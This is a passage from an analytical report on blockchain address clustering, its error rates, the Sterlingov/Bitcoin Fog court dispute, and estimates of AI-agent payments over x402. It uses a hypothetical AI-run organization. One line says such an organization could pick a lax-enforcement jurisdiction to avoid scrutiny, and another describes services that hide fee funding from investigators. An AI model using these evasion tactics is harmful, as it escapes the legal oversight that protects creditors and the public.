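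The method sorted only 497,289 Ethereum addresses into 62,681 clusters, although the study extracted 226 million Ethereum keys. But when the same key has signed on both blockchains, that is strong evidence of a single signer, because both signatures required the same secret number. It is still possible that one person stole the number from another.

Transactions on the Cardano blockchain spend outputs whole, as on Bitcoin, but Cardano also runs smart contracts and pays rewards to people who stake its currency. In *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain*, Chegenizadeh, Rafati Niya and Tessone (2025) adapted the common-input rule by leaving out smart contract addresses, since anyone who meets a contract's conditions can spend from it. Their second rule groups addresses that assign their staking rewards to the same key, because few people would give their rewards to somebody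 else. The two rules grouped 40.3 million addresses into 8.8 million clusters, about three quarters of which contained a single address.

### What tracing companies disclose

Police and exchanges can buy clustering and labels from specialist companies. A user types in an address, and the software might report that it belongs to a certain exchange, or that a third of its money came from a known theft.

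It is harder to find out how the software reaches its results. Möser and Narayanan noted in 2021 that these companies' techniques and data were not openly available to researchers, apart from some limited sharing. Besides their commercial interest, the companies have a good reason for secrecy, since criminals could use a full description to avoid detection. But a defendant whose case depends on a label has an equally good reason to see the evidence for it.

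Some companies describe some of their methods. Merkle Science explains a technique called dusting, in which it sends a negligible sum to an exchange's deposit address and watches where the exchange forwards it. This reveals the exchange's working wallets, much as the 2013 purchases did. Merkle Science's *Transforming Blockchain Security* describes grouping addresses through the transactions that create new smart contracts. If one address has created a thousand contracts, the ledger links all of them to it. A reader can follow the logic of both methods but would need the underlying data to check any label.

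Outsiders have occasionally worked out a service's grouping rules. In *Bitcoin Address Clustering Method Based on Multiple Heuristic Conditions*, He, He and colleagues (2021) did this for WalletExplorer, a well-known website that groups Bitcoin addresses, and its developer confirmed that they were right.

### Exchange records and the rules behind them

An exchange is often the best place to get a name. Meiklejohn and colleagues argued that so much bitcoin passed through a few services that an agency with subpoena power would be well placed to identify who was paying whom. The investigator follows the money to a deposit address, then requires the exchange to identify the customer who uses it. The exchange does not need to know anything about the earlier payments.

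This works only if the exchange has checked who its customers are. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, extended them to cryptocurrency businesses in October 2018 and added detailed requirements in June 2019. Under these standards, exchanges and companies that keep customers' keys are supposed to be licensed or registered and to identify their customers.

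They also have to follow the Travel Rule. When one of these businesses sends cryptocurrency to another for a customer, it must collect, keep, and pass on details of the sender and recipient. It sends these details in private messages, so someone reading the blockchain sees only the payment.

FATF can't make law itself, so it relies on governments to legislate for its Travel Rule. According to FATF (2026), 91 of the 109 countries and territories that answered its latest survey question on the rule (83%) had done so, up from 73% a year earlier. But 55 of the 91 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action focused on the rule. An AI-run organization that wanted to avoid questions could look for an exchange in one of those 55.

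In the United States, FinCEN announced in March 2013 that cryptocurrency exchanges count as money transmitters, which must register with it and run anti-money-laundering programs. The American Travel Rule is older than Bitcoin and applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. FinCEN confirmed in May 2019 that the rule covers cryptocurrency.

The European Union's Regulation 2023/1113, which has applied since 30 December 2024, is stricter and requires sender and recipient details for transfers of any size. When a customer moves more than €1,000 between an exchange and a wallet that no company holds, the exchange must also assess whether the wallet belongs to the customer, so its files then link a private wallet to a name.

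From 10 July 2027, Regulation 2024/1624 will forbid cryptocurrency companies to keep anonymous accounts, or accounts that let customers disguise their transactions, for example with coins designed for privacy. People will still be able to hold their own keys, because the ban covers only accounts that a company provides.

These rules don't cover payments between two wallets whose users hold their own keys, because no regulated business takes part. Of the 66 countries and territories that rated the risk of such payments for FATF, 58 called it high. The warehouse organization can pay a contractor's own wallet every Friday without anyone recording a name. The contractor's name becomes available when she sells the stablecoins on an exchange.

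The name on an exchange account may also belong to a front. In June 2025, Spanish police broke up an investment fraud network that had allegedly laundered about €460 million from more than 5,000 victims. The network operated through companies and bank accounts in Hong Kong. FATF reports that it moved the proceeds through exchange accounts in different names. An investigator who obtained one of those names would still have had to find out who gave the orders.

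### Names from leaks, seizures and undercover purchases

Some owners publish their addresses. A charity posts one for donations, and a Wyoming DAO company has to file an identifier for its smart contracts with the state. Meiklejohn and colleagues collected more than 5,000 public address labels, but trusted them less than the labels they assigned through their own purchases, because anyone can attach someone else's name to an address.

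Outsiders can also link people to addresses they never mentioned. *Pseudonymity at Risk* (Smirnov, Schmid and Victor, 2026) studies how this can be done by matching scraps of information to the ledger. Its main example is Celsius Network, a cryptocurrency platform that went bankrupt. In October 2022, documents from the case listed customers by name, with the date, asset and exact amount of each transaction. The customers' blockchain addresses had been removed, but this did little to protect them.

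The researchers didn't use the leaked names. They took the real deposits into 11 known Celsius addresses and asked how often the same kind of details would fit only one depositor's address:

| What the outsider knows about a deposit | Share of depositors' addresses singled out |
|---|---|
| Day and asset | 0.6% |
| Exact amount | 75% |
| Day, asset and exact amount | 86% |

Identification depends almost entirely on the exact amount, because thousands of people may deposit 1,000 stablecoins but perhaps only one has deposited 1,013.27. A leaked invoice could expose the warehouse organization in the same way if it gave the exact sum a shop had paid.

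Social media posts contain similar clues. Smirnov and colleagues used a language model to search 10,000 posts about cryptocurrency and found at least one usable clue in about 24% of them. Nearly half of the clues were about which tokens someone held or had moved, and knowing the token usually narrows the search much less than knowing an exact amount.

Police can also find private keys on a seized laptop or server, compute the matching addresses, and look up every payment those addresses have made. The keys show that the machine could sign the payments. Police need other evidence to establish who was using it, or whether a program was running on it unattended.

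An undercover purchase would be a good way to start investigating the warehouse organization, because it has to tell customers where to pay. Suppose it keeps all its money at one Ethereum address.

1. The investigator poses as a small shop and pays for a month's storage. This reveals the organization's address.
2. The ledger shows that the address pays about $580 a week to each of ten others, and about $6,500 a month to an eleventh. The investigator can already guess that it has ten workers and a large fixed cost.
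3. The $6,500 arrives at an exchange's deposit address. The exchange, on receiving a court order, names Bob's LLC as the customer and Bob as the person who opened the account.
4. Several contractors sell their stablecoins on exchanges, so further orders produce their names too.
5. The investigator goes back to the address's first transaction. An ordinary Ethereum address needs ether for fees before it can send anything, so somebody had to supply the first ether. If it came from Alice's exchange account, Alice is probably the founder, or knows who is.

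Steps 3 and 4 identify people who work for the organization, who may have no idea what sends their instructions. Only step 5 points toward whoever set it up, and a careful founder would try to hide that payment. FATF reports that some services now obscure where the money for fees comes from. If Alice used one, the investigator might get eleven names without finding the founder.

### Comparing clusters with subsidiaries

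An investigator can draw a company group as a graph, with a point for each registered company and a line from each parent to the companies it owns. A cluster graph looks similar, but each point is a cluster of addresses and the lines show payments rather than ownership.

| | Graph of subsidiaries | Graph of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| A point is | A registered company | Addresses that probably share a controller |
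| A line is | Ownership, as stated in a filing or accounts | Money that moved |
| Adding a point takes | A filing, and usually a fee | A new random number |
| A point can be sued | Yes | No, until someone finds the person or company behind it |
| Typical mistake | A missing or false filing | A wrong inference |

Investigators can learn very little from the number of addresses a business uses. A business with 5,000 addresses may simply give each customer a different one to pay. Because addresses are free, it is hard to estimate how many separate parties use a blockchain, as Yasir notes in *Behavior-Based Address Clustering in Account-Based Blockchains*. The number of companies in a group is more informative, because somebody decided to form each one and each usually has its own debts. A group with 40 subsidiaries can therefore place a risk in any of 40 companies.

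Clustering makes the count more useful, but a cluster isn't equivalent to a company. Mt. Gox was one business, but its addresses formed 20 clusters under the common-input rule. Five subsidiaries that share a wallet would form one cluster, even though a creditor of one normally couldn't collect from the other four.

Payments between clusters can reveal more than the clusters themselves. Suppose Alice's software runs three LLCs, one each in Delaware, Wyoming and New York, each with a different name, agent and nominee. Nothing in the three registries connects them. On the ledger, however, the same cluster sent each company its first $5,000, and each company sends money back to that cluster at the end of every month.

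A lender's customers would produce much the same graph, so the investigator has to look at the amounts. Suppose the three companies finish March with $12,000, $9,000 and $15,000, then send back $7,000, $4,000 and $10,000, leaving each with exactly $5,000. In April they earn different amounts, but each again keeps $5,000. A lender normally collects what the borrower owes, whereas an owner can take whatever is left over. Three unrelated businesses are very unlikely to send all their spare cash to the same stranger every month, so common control is by far the most likely explanation.

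This evidence disappears if the companies move the money through ordinary bank accounts, or through an exchange that pays all its customers from the same wallet. It also doesn't show who owns the three LLCs on paper. For a lawsuit, the investigator would still need the names and agents listed in the registries.

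## How often address clustering is wrong, and what it cannot see

Clustering can put addresses with different controllers into one cluster (a false merge) or leave one controller's addresses in separate clusters (a false split). False merges are usually worse in a criminal case because they can attribute a stranger's payments to an innocent person, while false splits mostly cause investigators to miss things. In a count of AI-run organizations, false merges make the total too low and false splits make it too high.

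When a program combines strangers' payments into a single Bitcoin transaction, the common-input rule wrongly merges their addresses into one cluster. The rule made the opposite error in the 2013 study, where it split the addresses of one exchange, Mt. Gox, into 20 clusters.

Analysts usually face a trade-off between grouping different owners' addresses together and splitting one owner's addresses across several clusters. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) accepts more splitting by using only the common-input rule, after filtering out jointly built transactions, because other rules tend to produce false positives. The paper reports 69 clusters with 1,563 addresses linked to online trading fraud, and 147 clusters with 968 addresses linked to emails threatening to expose people's sex lives. The second group averages fewer than seven addresses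 per cluster, so the 147 clusters could easily belong to far fewer than 147 criminals.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an investigator follows a chain of links from one address to another, and each link has the same chance e of being wrong, independently of the rest. The chance that all n links are right is

P(all correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each link has a 1% chance of being wrong, a chain of 10 links is fully correct about 90% of the time, a chain of 100 about 37% of the time, and a chain of 500 less than 1% of the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% would make a chain of 100 links fully correct about 90% of the time.

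Real errors are rarely independent. If a wallet program handles change in an unusual way, a clustering rule may fail in the same way for thousands of its users. But if two addresses are connected by several separate links, one bad link does no harm.

The damage also depends on what a bad link connects. If it adds one stranger's address to Alice's cluster, most of the cluster is still right. But suppose two exchanges have 2 million and 3 million addresses, and their customers constantly send money from one to the other. If a change rule mistakes just one of those payments for change, it merges the exchanges into a cluster of 5 million addresses, and six trillion pairs of addresses wrongly appear to share a controller.

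Researchers call the mistaken merging of different owners' clusters "cluster collapse". According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016), the common-input rule works well partly because people reuse addresses and combine them when they don't have to. The paper also found "super-clusters", very large clusters at the center of Bitcoin's payment flows. Wrongly merging two of them would distort many other results.

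### The main test of the change rules

To measure these errors, researchers need independent information about who controlled which addresses, which wallet owners rarely provide. Möser and Narayanan knew of only one earlier study of change rules that had this information. In 2015, its researchers used a weakness in a wallet program to extract the addresses of 37,585 wallets and tested four rules on them.

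Möser and Narayanan built a much larger substitute from the ledger itself:

1. They took every Bitcoin transaction up to the end of June 2021 and grouped the addresses with the common-input rule, leaving out transactions that appeared to be jointly built.
2. They looked for payments with two outputs where the sender had later spent one of them alongside other coins from the same cluster. That later transaction reveals which output was the change. They found 53.41 million such payments.
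3. They removed doubtful cases, such as payments where both outputs went back to the sender's cluster, and everything from the Mt. Gox cluster, which showed signs of collapse. They also dropped 15.17 million payments whose change address was already known at the time, many of them from gambling sites that used the same few addresses over and over.

This left 35.26 million transactions from 3.6 million clusters, about 5.4% of all Bitcoin transactions at the time. They could then apply each of their 26 rules to these transactions and check whether it identified the change correctly.

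Most of the rules were seldom wrong, but a typical rule found the change in only 10% to 30% of transactions. Rules based on the payment itself found the change less often over time, probably because round amounts became rarer, while rules that compare wallet settings improved as Bitcoin offered more settings to compare.

Möser and Narayanan therefore tried combining the rules in two ways. The first was a simple vote, which accepts an output as change if more rules choose it than the other output by a large enough margin. The second was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, which they trained on 80% of the transactions and tested on the rest. When they allowed each method to mistake 0.06% of payments for change, or six in 10,000, the vote found 39% of the true change outputs and the random forest found 82%.

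The model did less well on outside data. One measure is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen change output above a randomly chosen payment, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.9986 on the original test, 0.996 on 11,196 ransom payments, and 0.976 on 268,774 payments between known services such as exchanges. The last score is still high, but it falls short of 1 by about 17 times as much as the first, and mistakes do the most damage in payments between large services.

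They then applied the model to about 310 million transactions whose change was unknown. They accepted a link only if the model gave it at least a 99% chance of being right. At that threshold, the model had mistaken 0.044% of payments for change in testing. It found the change in about half of the transactions. If the same error rate held across all the transactions, about 130,000 of the new links were wrong.

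That was enough to ruin the result, because one cluster grew to 223.9 million addresses and included 113 of the 273 clusters that had known labels. To prevent this, Möser and Narayanan had their program refuse to merge a sender with a recipient if the model gave the output less than a 1% chance of being change, even if other links connected them. This blocked 413,608 merges.

| Method | Payments mistaken for change in testing | Effect on the 273 labeled clusters |
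|---|---|---|
| Model, all merges allowed | 0.044% | 113 in one giant cluster |
| Model, conflicting merges blocked | 0.044% | 7 cases of collapse |
| Model, conflicting merges blocked | 0.1% | 12 cases of collapse |
| Model, conflicting merges blocked | 1% | 60 cases of collapse |
| A 2013 change rule, applied without manual checks | Not set | 177 in one giant cluster |

Meiklejohn and colleagues, who devised the 2013 rule, warned that it needed manual checks, but later researchers often lack the knowledge or tools to do them. A chart based on "standard clustering" is therefore hard to judge without knowing which rules the analysts used and how they kept unrelated clusters from merging.

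Missing links also distort results. With the improved clusters, the estimated flow from 15 darknet markets (hidden websites that mostly sell illegal goods) to exchanges rose 13.8%, from 823,839 to 937,330 bitcoin. The estimated number of bitcoin changing hands each day fell 11.9%, because more apparent payments turned out to be people moving their own money.

The main weakness of this test is its ground truth, which comes from the common-input rule and so includes any mistakes that rule makes. People who never reuse or combine addresses hardly appear in the data, and people who want to hide are more likely to avoid doing either. The results also apply only to Bitcoin, so they don't show how often a deposit-address rule would be wrong about the warehouse organization's stablecoin payments.

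### The dispute in *United States v. Sterlingov*

Tracing companies' error rates became an issue in court when American prosecutors charged Roman Sterlingov with running Bitcoin Fog. Like Tornado Cash, Bitcoin Fog was a mixer, a service that pools coins to make them harder to trace. According to Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024), the government's experts used Reactor, a program made by the tracing company Chainalysis, to attribute more than 900,000 addresses to the mixer.

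Schwinger (2024) explains in *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* that the program applies the common-input rule and looks for a service's "fingerprint", such as the size of its transactions or the way it schedules them. It can also add information from leaks, court documents and exchanges, though the experts made little use of that in this case.

Elizabeth Bisbee of Chainalysis testified that she was unaware of a "single false positive" and that the software tended to leave addresses out. But the company did not record its rates of false positives or false negatives. Her experience is some evidence that the software is accurate, but even an honest expert may not hear about errors if nobody keeps count of them.

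Luke Scholl, an FBI analyst, offered a better kind of evidence. When Reactor attributed an address to an exchange and investigators subpoenaed that exchange, the exchange's records consistently matched the attribution. This supports the software's results for exchanges, but it is weaker evidence about mixers, whose operators don't usually answer subpoenas, and about missed addresses, which investigators wouldn't know to ask about.

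The government also had evidence from a cooperating defendant, who had reviewed a set of clustered addresses and found 99.9146% of the results accurate, or about 1 in 1,170 wrong. At that rate, 900,000 addresses would include roughly 770 errors. FBI agents had also made undercover payments through Bitcoin Fog and traced five of its addresses by hand. Reactor had found four of them. The fifth was a false split, but five addresses are far too few to estimate an error rate.

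The defense relied on Jonelle Still of CipherTrace, a rival tracing company. According to Fortune (2024), she called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and the investigation "massively incomplete" in a 41-page report, and noted that no standards body oversees the industry. Schwinger writes that the defense's expert accepted the common-input rule as "highly reliable" but considered the fingerprint method "error-prone". Sterlingov's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, called the software "junk science".

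Chainalysis also resisted requests for its source code, according to Accounting Today's *Wall Street Backed Crypto Tracer Under Attack Ahead of Trial*. But at the court's urging, the government gave the defense a more detailed account of the program's rules than its experts had first provided, according to a filing quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence in February 2024. Under federal rules, the prosecution had to show that the experts' methods were more likely than not reliable. Moss was satisfied for several reasons:

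- Experts on both sides had largely reproduced Reactor's results, and so had another company's software.
- Academic researchers widely accepted the common-input rule, although nobody had peer-reviewed Reactor itself.
- The undercover payments and the comparisons with other methods made up for the missing error rate.
- Police and businesses relied on such tools every day.

Moss gave little weight to the criticism of the fingerprint method because the expert's employer was developing its own version. That seems one of the weaker parts of the ruling, since a competitor may work on a method because the existing version makes mistakes.

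The case also involved two questions: which addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog, and who ran it. Clustering is mainly a way to answer the first. Sterlingov had acknowledged that Reactor correctly linked Bitcoin Fog to his accounts, but a customer's accounts would have such links too. To show that he ran the service, prosecutors also used his forum posts, IP address records and materials found in his possession. The jury convicted him in March 2024, and he was sentenced to 12.5 years in prison.

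*Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence* (Keely, 2025) reports that Sterlingov appealed, arguing that prosecutors had charged him in the wrong district and relied on circumstantial forensic evidence. A pardon campaign page, *Roman Sterlingov*, says that another tracing company, ChainArgos, filed a brief supporting him, which argued that the trial evidence involved addresses outside Chainalysis's own Bitcoin Fog clusters. If so, the prosecution's tracing depended on links that Chainalysis's software had not made.

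The appeals court heard the case in May 2026 and later upheld the conviction. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court found the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer sufficiently reliable. The ruling covered only the evidence in this case and did not establish an error rate for Chainalysis.

### Comparing commercial clusters with seized records

Academic researchers have had trouble filling this gap. *Exploring Unconfirmed Transactions for Effective Bitcoin Address Clustering* (2023) proposes new rules based on payments still waiting to enter a block, but its researchers had no ground truth to test them on. They note that several studies use labels from the website WalletExplorer as ground truth. Since WalletExplorer groups addresses by its own rules, testing against its labels partly measures whether two sets of rules agree.

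Seized servers are a much better source. In *Ghost Clusters*, Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2025) compared Chainalysis's attributions with seized records from the mixer BestMixer and the darknet markets Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. They first interviewed police investigators about how they used tracing tools, then compared the addresses, the flows of money, and the roles the addresses played.

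Chainalysis had a false positive rate below 0.5%. Its accuracy otherwise ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%, and the researchers describe its results as a reliable lower bound. If the software links an address to one of these services, the link is very probably right, but the absence of a link is weak evidence that the address belonged to none of them. At the bottom of the range, the true activity could be about four times what the software shows.

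This broadly supports Bisbee's testimony that the software errs by leaving addresses out, though the fact that she knew of no false positives evidently didn't prove there were none. It also partly supports the complaint that tracing can be massively incomplete. The study covers only three services, all of which police had already investigated, so they may be better mapped than most. Lubbertsen and colleagues also found that coverage changed over time and depended heavily on identifying a few key addresses. Adding a second tracing company made the results harder to generalize.

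### Where the public trail breaks

Even perfect rules would fail where the ledger doesn't contain the information they need. Jointly built Bitcoin transactions, usually called CoinJoins, contradict the assumption behind the common-input rule. Analysts can recognize and exclude many of them, as Möser and Narayanan did, but the two researchers said that some errors could remain. In a PayJoin, the recipient also supplies an input, so an analyst who mistakes it for an ordinary payment will merge the payer's and recipient's addresses into one cluster.

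Finding a mixer's addresses is a different task from matching one customer's deposit with a withdrawal. *Ghost Clusters* measured the first task. As an example of the second, suppose 50 people each deposit 1 bitcoin and 50 payments of 1 bitcoin later come out. Without further clues, an investigator who picks one payment as a given customer's withdrawal has a 2% chance of being right. Timing and amounts may improve the odds, but a report should still give a probability, because a single line from deposit to withdrawal would hide the uncertainty.

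Privacy coins hide some of the information that Bitcoin makes public. Monero conceals amounts and mixes each real input with decoys, which leaves little usable data for the ordinary clustering rules. In Zcash, hiding a payment is optional, and observers can still see money entering and leaving the hidden part of the system. After researchers reported habits that exposed users, Zcash's founders changed their privacy advice. Recovery rates from before such changes are a poor guide to current payments, and one coin's rate doesn't apply to another.

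Transfers between blockchains have become a bigger problem as the number of blockchains and swap services has grown. *A Survey of Transaction Tracing Techniques for Blockchain Systems* (2025) describes the recent spread of exchange services that let people swap tokens without handing them to a company. Investigators may then have no customer file to request. The tracing company Global Ledger (2026) reports that more than $2.01 billion of stolen funds went through bridges between blockchains in 2025, nearly half of all losses and over three times as much as went through mixers and privacy services.

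A bridge still leaves a payment on each blockchain. If $10,013 goes in and $10,003 comes out a minute later, the two probably match, but with thousands of similar payments an investigator can easily choose the wrong one. Some bridges record which deposit led to which payout, which can make the match nearly certain. The $2.01 billion therefore measures how much tracing has to cross between blockchains, but gives little indication of how much of it fails.

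Exchanges also interrupt the trail of payments. Suppose Alice deposits $5,000, and the exchange later pays Bob $5,000 from the wallet it uses for all its customers. Alice need not have paid Bob. A clustering program may correctly identify the wallet as the exchange's, but an investigator who treats the exchange's payments as Alice's misattributes them. Normally, only the exchange's own records could show which customer a payment was made for.

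Ethereum has a similar problem with relayers, services that submit other people's transactions and pay the blockchain fee. A program that reads only the sender field will treat the relayer as the sender and may group hundreds of unrelated customers together. The original customer's address or signature is often elsewhere in the transaction's data, so an analyst can use it to correct the error. But because the relayer pays the fee, the fee payment does not show who funded the customer.

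In Global Ledger's *Laundering Race 2025*, analysts stop tracing money when it reaches services that obscure it or pool customers' funds, because going further "often carries a high risk of error". This keeps false links out of the totals, but the totals also omit wherever the money went next.

### Cases solved years later

Many of these limits matter less because investigators don't need to solve a case immediately. An address that nobody can identify today may be linked to its owner in five years, after police seize a server or somebody makes a careless payment, and its whole history will still be on the ledger. A person who wants to stay hidden therefore has to avoid revealing mistakes for as long as anyone is looking.

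One documented example is Bitcoin Fog, which the consultancy Stout writes ran for nearly 10 years and moved over 1.2 million bitcoin, worth about $400 million at the time of the transactions. L33tz and Baydakova report that police arrested Sterlingov at Los Angeles airport only in April 2021. After the verdict, the U.S. Department of Justice credited investigators with "painstakingly tracing bitcoin through the blockchain". Prosecutors like to advertise such work, and this case also needed evidence from outside the ledger, but they could still use payments that were years old by the time of the trial.

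Estimates of crypto crime show the same delay on a larger scale. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (Chainalysis, 2025) raised the company's estimate of illicit cryptocurrency payments in 2023 to $46.1 billion, from $24.2 billion a year earlier. Much of the increase came from identifying more organizations, such as vendors on Huione, a marketplace that launderers used. A low first-year count of AI-run organizations could be just as misleading.

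Some errors and gaps remain or get worse with time. Exchanges close or delete old records, witnesses forget, and the deadline for a lawsuit may pass. A wrong label can also go uncorrected for years and affect every analysis that relies on it. If the ledger never recorded the link between a mixer's deposit and withdrawal, that link won't appear there later, although records seized from the mixer might supply it.

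Anyone can store the ledger and apply better clustering rules to it later. Turning the results into names is much easier for police, who can search homes, seize servers and compel exchanges to answer. Deuber, Ronge and Rückert (2022) note that American law enforcement agencies also pay tracing companies millions of dollars a year. Journalists and researchers have to rely on leaks, published addresses and test purchases. A creditor can sue and ask a court for an exchange's records, but that costs money and the court must have power over the exchange. If the warehouse organization owed a contractor $2,500, she could watch its wallet for years and never be able to afford the lawsuit needed to find out who set it up.

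## Can outsiders tell an AI's payments from a person's or a script's?

Even if police have grouped the warehouse organization's addresses correctly and an exchange has named Alice as the likely founder, the police still don't know whether Alice or an AI system makes the decisions. Clustering can show that one party controls a set of addresses, but that party could be using a person, a fixed script or an AI to decide what to pay.

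*SoK*, a survey of security in AI-run commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes systems by how they reach decisions. It defines an autonomous financial agent as one that runs on a language model, holds funds, plans its own transactions and doesn't wait for a human to approve each one. This definition excludes trading bots that follow fixed rules and tools that ask a human to confirm.

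Suppose the business pays $0.01 to check a delivery address. Alice might click a button, a script might check the address on every new order, or an AI agent might decide to check this address because it looks doubtful. The ledger shows the same $0.01 payment in all three cases. Switching between these arrangements doesn't require a new key, so a business could hand its decisions to an AI without having to change anything on the blockchain.

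### How an x402 payment works

The obvious place to look for AI payments is x402, which Coinbase launched in May 2025 with AI agents in mind. It revives a web status code, 402 or "Payment Required", that the web's engineers set aside in 1997 for a kind of payment that never caught on. Alice's agent would buy the address check like this:

1. The agent's software requests the check from the seller's server.
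2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the seller's blockchain address and the token it accepts, usually the stablecoin USDC.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization, a message that lets exactly $0.01 of its USDC move to that address.
4. The software repeats the request with the authorization attached.
5. A facilitator, a service that settles payments for sellers, checks the authorization, sends it to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
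6. The USDC contract moves the cent and records that the authorization is now used. The server sends back the result.

The ledger records the addresses of the facilitator, buyer and seller, along with the amount and time. The web request stays between buyer and seller, so the public can't see what the agent bought or whether it arrived. According to *A402* (2026), facilitators send payments without verifying that the seller has done the work.

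These steps don't require an AI. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the tracing company TRM Labs, points out that anyone who can write a script can follow the same steps and leave an identical record. Researchers also have to infer that a payment used x402, mainly from the known addresses of facilitators, because other services use the same kind of signed authorization.

Some data providers don't address this question. Dune classifies every settlement in its *agentic payments* dataset, which covers x402 and a similar protocol, as commerce between businesses, with "high" confidence.

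### How much of x402 is one party paying itself

It helps to know whether a payment went to someone other than the payer before asking whether an AI made it. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built. They counted every USDC transfer that used a signed authorization and came through one of 30 known facilitators between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, and found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million.

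Researchers usually spot fake trading by its regular timing, identical tiny amounts and many wallets with one funder. Those signs are much less useful here because legitimate software that buys data at a fixed price produces them too. Ling and colleagues relied mainly on whether the money went outside the payer's own group of wallets. They grouped wallets that shared a dedicated funder or whose addresses had the same improbable ending, and sorted the payments into three tiers.

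| Tier | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | An address pays itself, or the money circulates in a group that pays nobody outside it | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked cluster, but some money leaves the cluster | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer belongs to no known cluster | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

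Three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other. In a cluster called lnpay, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98.34% of the money back to the wallets' original funder.

People have a reason to inflate payment counts, since public rankings order services by number of payments and facilitators pay the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost about $356,000 in fees, none of it charged to the payers. When the largest facilitator began charging per payment on 1 January 2026, the number of daily payments dropped by roughly 684,000. Some wallet fleets were shutting down that month anyway, so the fee may not explain the whole drop.

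Real trade between independent parties came to at most $20.3 million, which is everything the ledger doesn't prove fictitious. Only $187,861 clearly went from unattributed payers to services in Coinbase's public catalog. The true figure could be almost anywhere between the two, because an internal payment might be a platform's bookkeeping for real customers, and a service outside the catalog might be genuine. Even the low figure may include payments between connected parties that the rules missed.

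Neither figure measures AI activity, because an independent buyer can be an ordinary script and an AI can move money between its operator's wallets.

### TRM's estimate of the AI share

TRM tried to measure the AI share directly. Hodge began with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments that known facilitators had settled since May 2025 on Base and two other blockchains, Solana and Polygon. Three screens then removed payments that didn't look like commerce:

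- payments from an address to itself,
- bulk flows from only one or two payers,
- payments to sellers with fewer than ten different buyers.

That left $25.62 million. Hodge applied two tests to the remaining payers. Under the permissive test, a payer might be an agent if a facilitator sent its payments, they averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. All the payments in the data came through facilitators, so in practice only size and variation matter. The strict test also requires that the pattern last for months and that the payer either appear in a public registry of AI agents or have paid more than one seller.

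The permissive test puts the AI share at 7.5% and the strict test at 0.6%:

0.075 × $25.62 million ≈ $1.92 million

0.006 × $25.62 million ≈ $154,000

That is between 0.3% and 3.6% of the $52.7 million Hodge started with. TRM also says agents moved only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. That range fits the strict test much better, since $154,000 over 16 months is about $9,600 a month.

TRM presents the two results as bounds, but the true share could be outside them because both tests can be wrong in either direction. Hodge admits that many of today's agents may have a single purpose and pay one service the same price repeatedly, so the tests would classify them as scripts. The tests can also mistake a script for an AI. A simple script that sends every customer email to a language model pays according to the email's length, so its amounts vary. If it uses two resellers for six months,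 it passes the strict test, even though the language model is only the service it pays for and doesn't decide on the payments.

The screens can also remove an AI's payments before the tests begin. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) describes a wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments to one address in 52 days, at 183,820 different prices. The payer could be an AI running continuously or a billing program, and TRM's screen for bulk flows is designed to remove such traffic in either case.

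TRM sells software for tracing and monitoring blockchain payments. It therefore has a reason to conclude, as Hodge does, that businesses will need new kinds of monitoring, but no obvious reason to find so few agents.

### Why the headline figures are so far apart

Published totals for x402 differ by a factor of more than a thousand, even for periods of similar length.

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, October 2026) reports Chainalysis's count of 138 million payments on Base. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) adds that the total across all blockchains was over 165 million payments and $50 million, and that 87% of the payments were for ten cents or less. Chainalysis and TRM roughly agree on the amount of money, but the coverage of Chainalysis's report describes all of it as spending by AI agents, while TRM attributes at most a few percent to them.

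The x402 protocol's website reports $24 million in payments over 30 days. Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, writes that the data company Allium found about $3 million for the same period. An analyst at Artemis Analytics then removed wallets that paid themselves or cycled money between addresses, which left $1.6 million. The low estimate is more believable because Levine is a partner at a16z crypto, which invests in this industry and would presumably prefer a higher number.

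Sources disagree about the period the $24 million covers. *A402* gives it as the total for x402's first seven months, but in July 2026 Vaughn (2026), in *Half of x402's Transaction Volume Is Artificial*, quoted it as the latest 30-day figure, along with 75.41 million payments. That count would fit late 2025, since Ling and colleagues found 64.3 million payments on Base alone in November, but not the summer of 2026. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found 11.64 million payments on Base, worth $639,049, in the 30 days to early August.

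Visa commissioned a longer count from Artemis, which excludes payments it identified as tests or wash trading.

| Count | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitquery, five blockchains | August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion |
| TRM, before screening | Since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Chainalysis, all blockchains | To September 2026 | Over 165 million | Over $50 million |
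| Ling and colleagues, Base only | 280 days to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| x402.org | 30 days | 75.41 million | $24 million |
| Visa and Artemis, filtered | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
| Allium | Same 30 days as x402.org | Not given | About $3 million |
| Artemis, filtered | Same 30 days as x402.org | Not given | $1.6 million |
| Jin and colleagues, Base only | 30 days to August 2026 | 11.64 million | $0.64 million |

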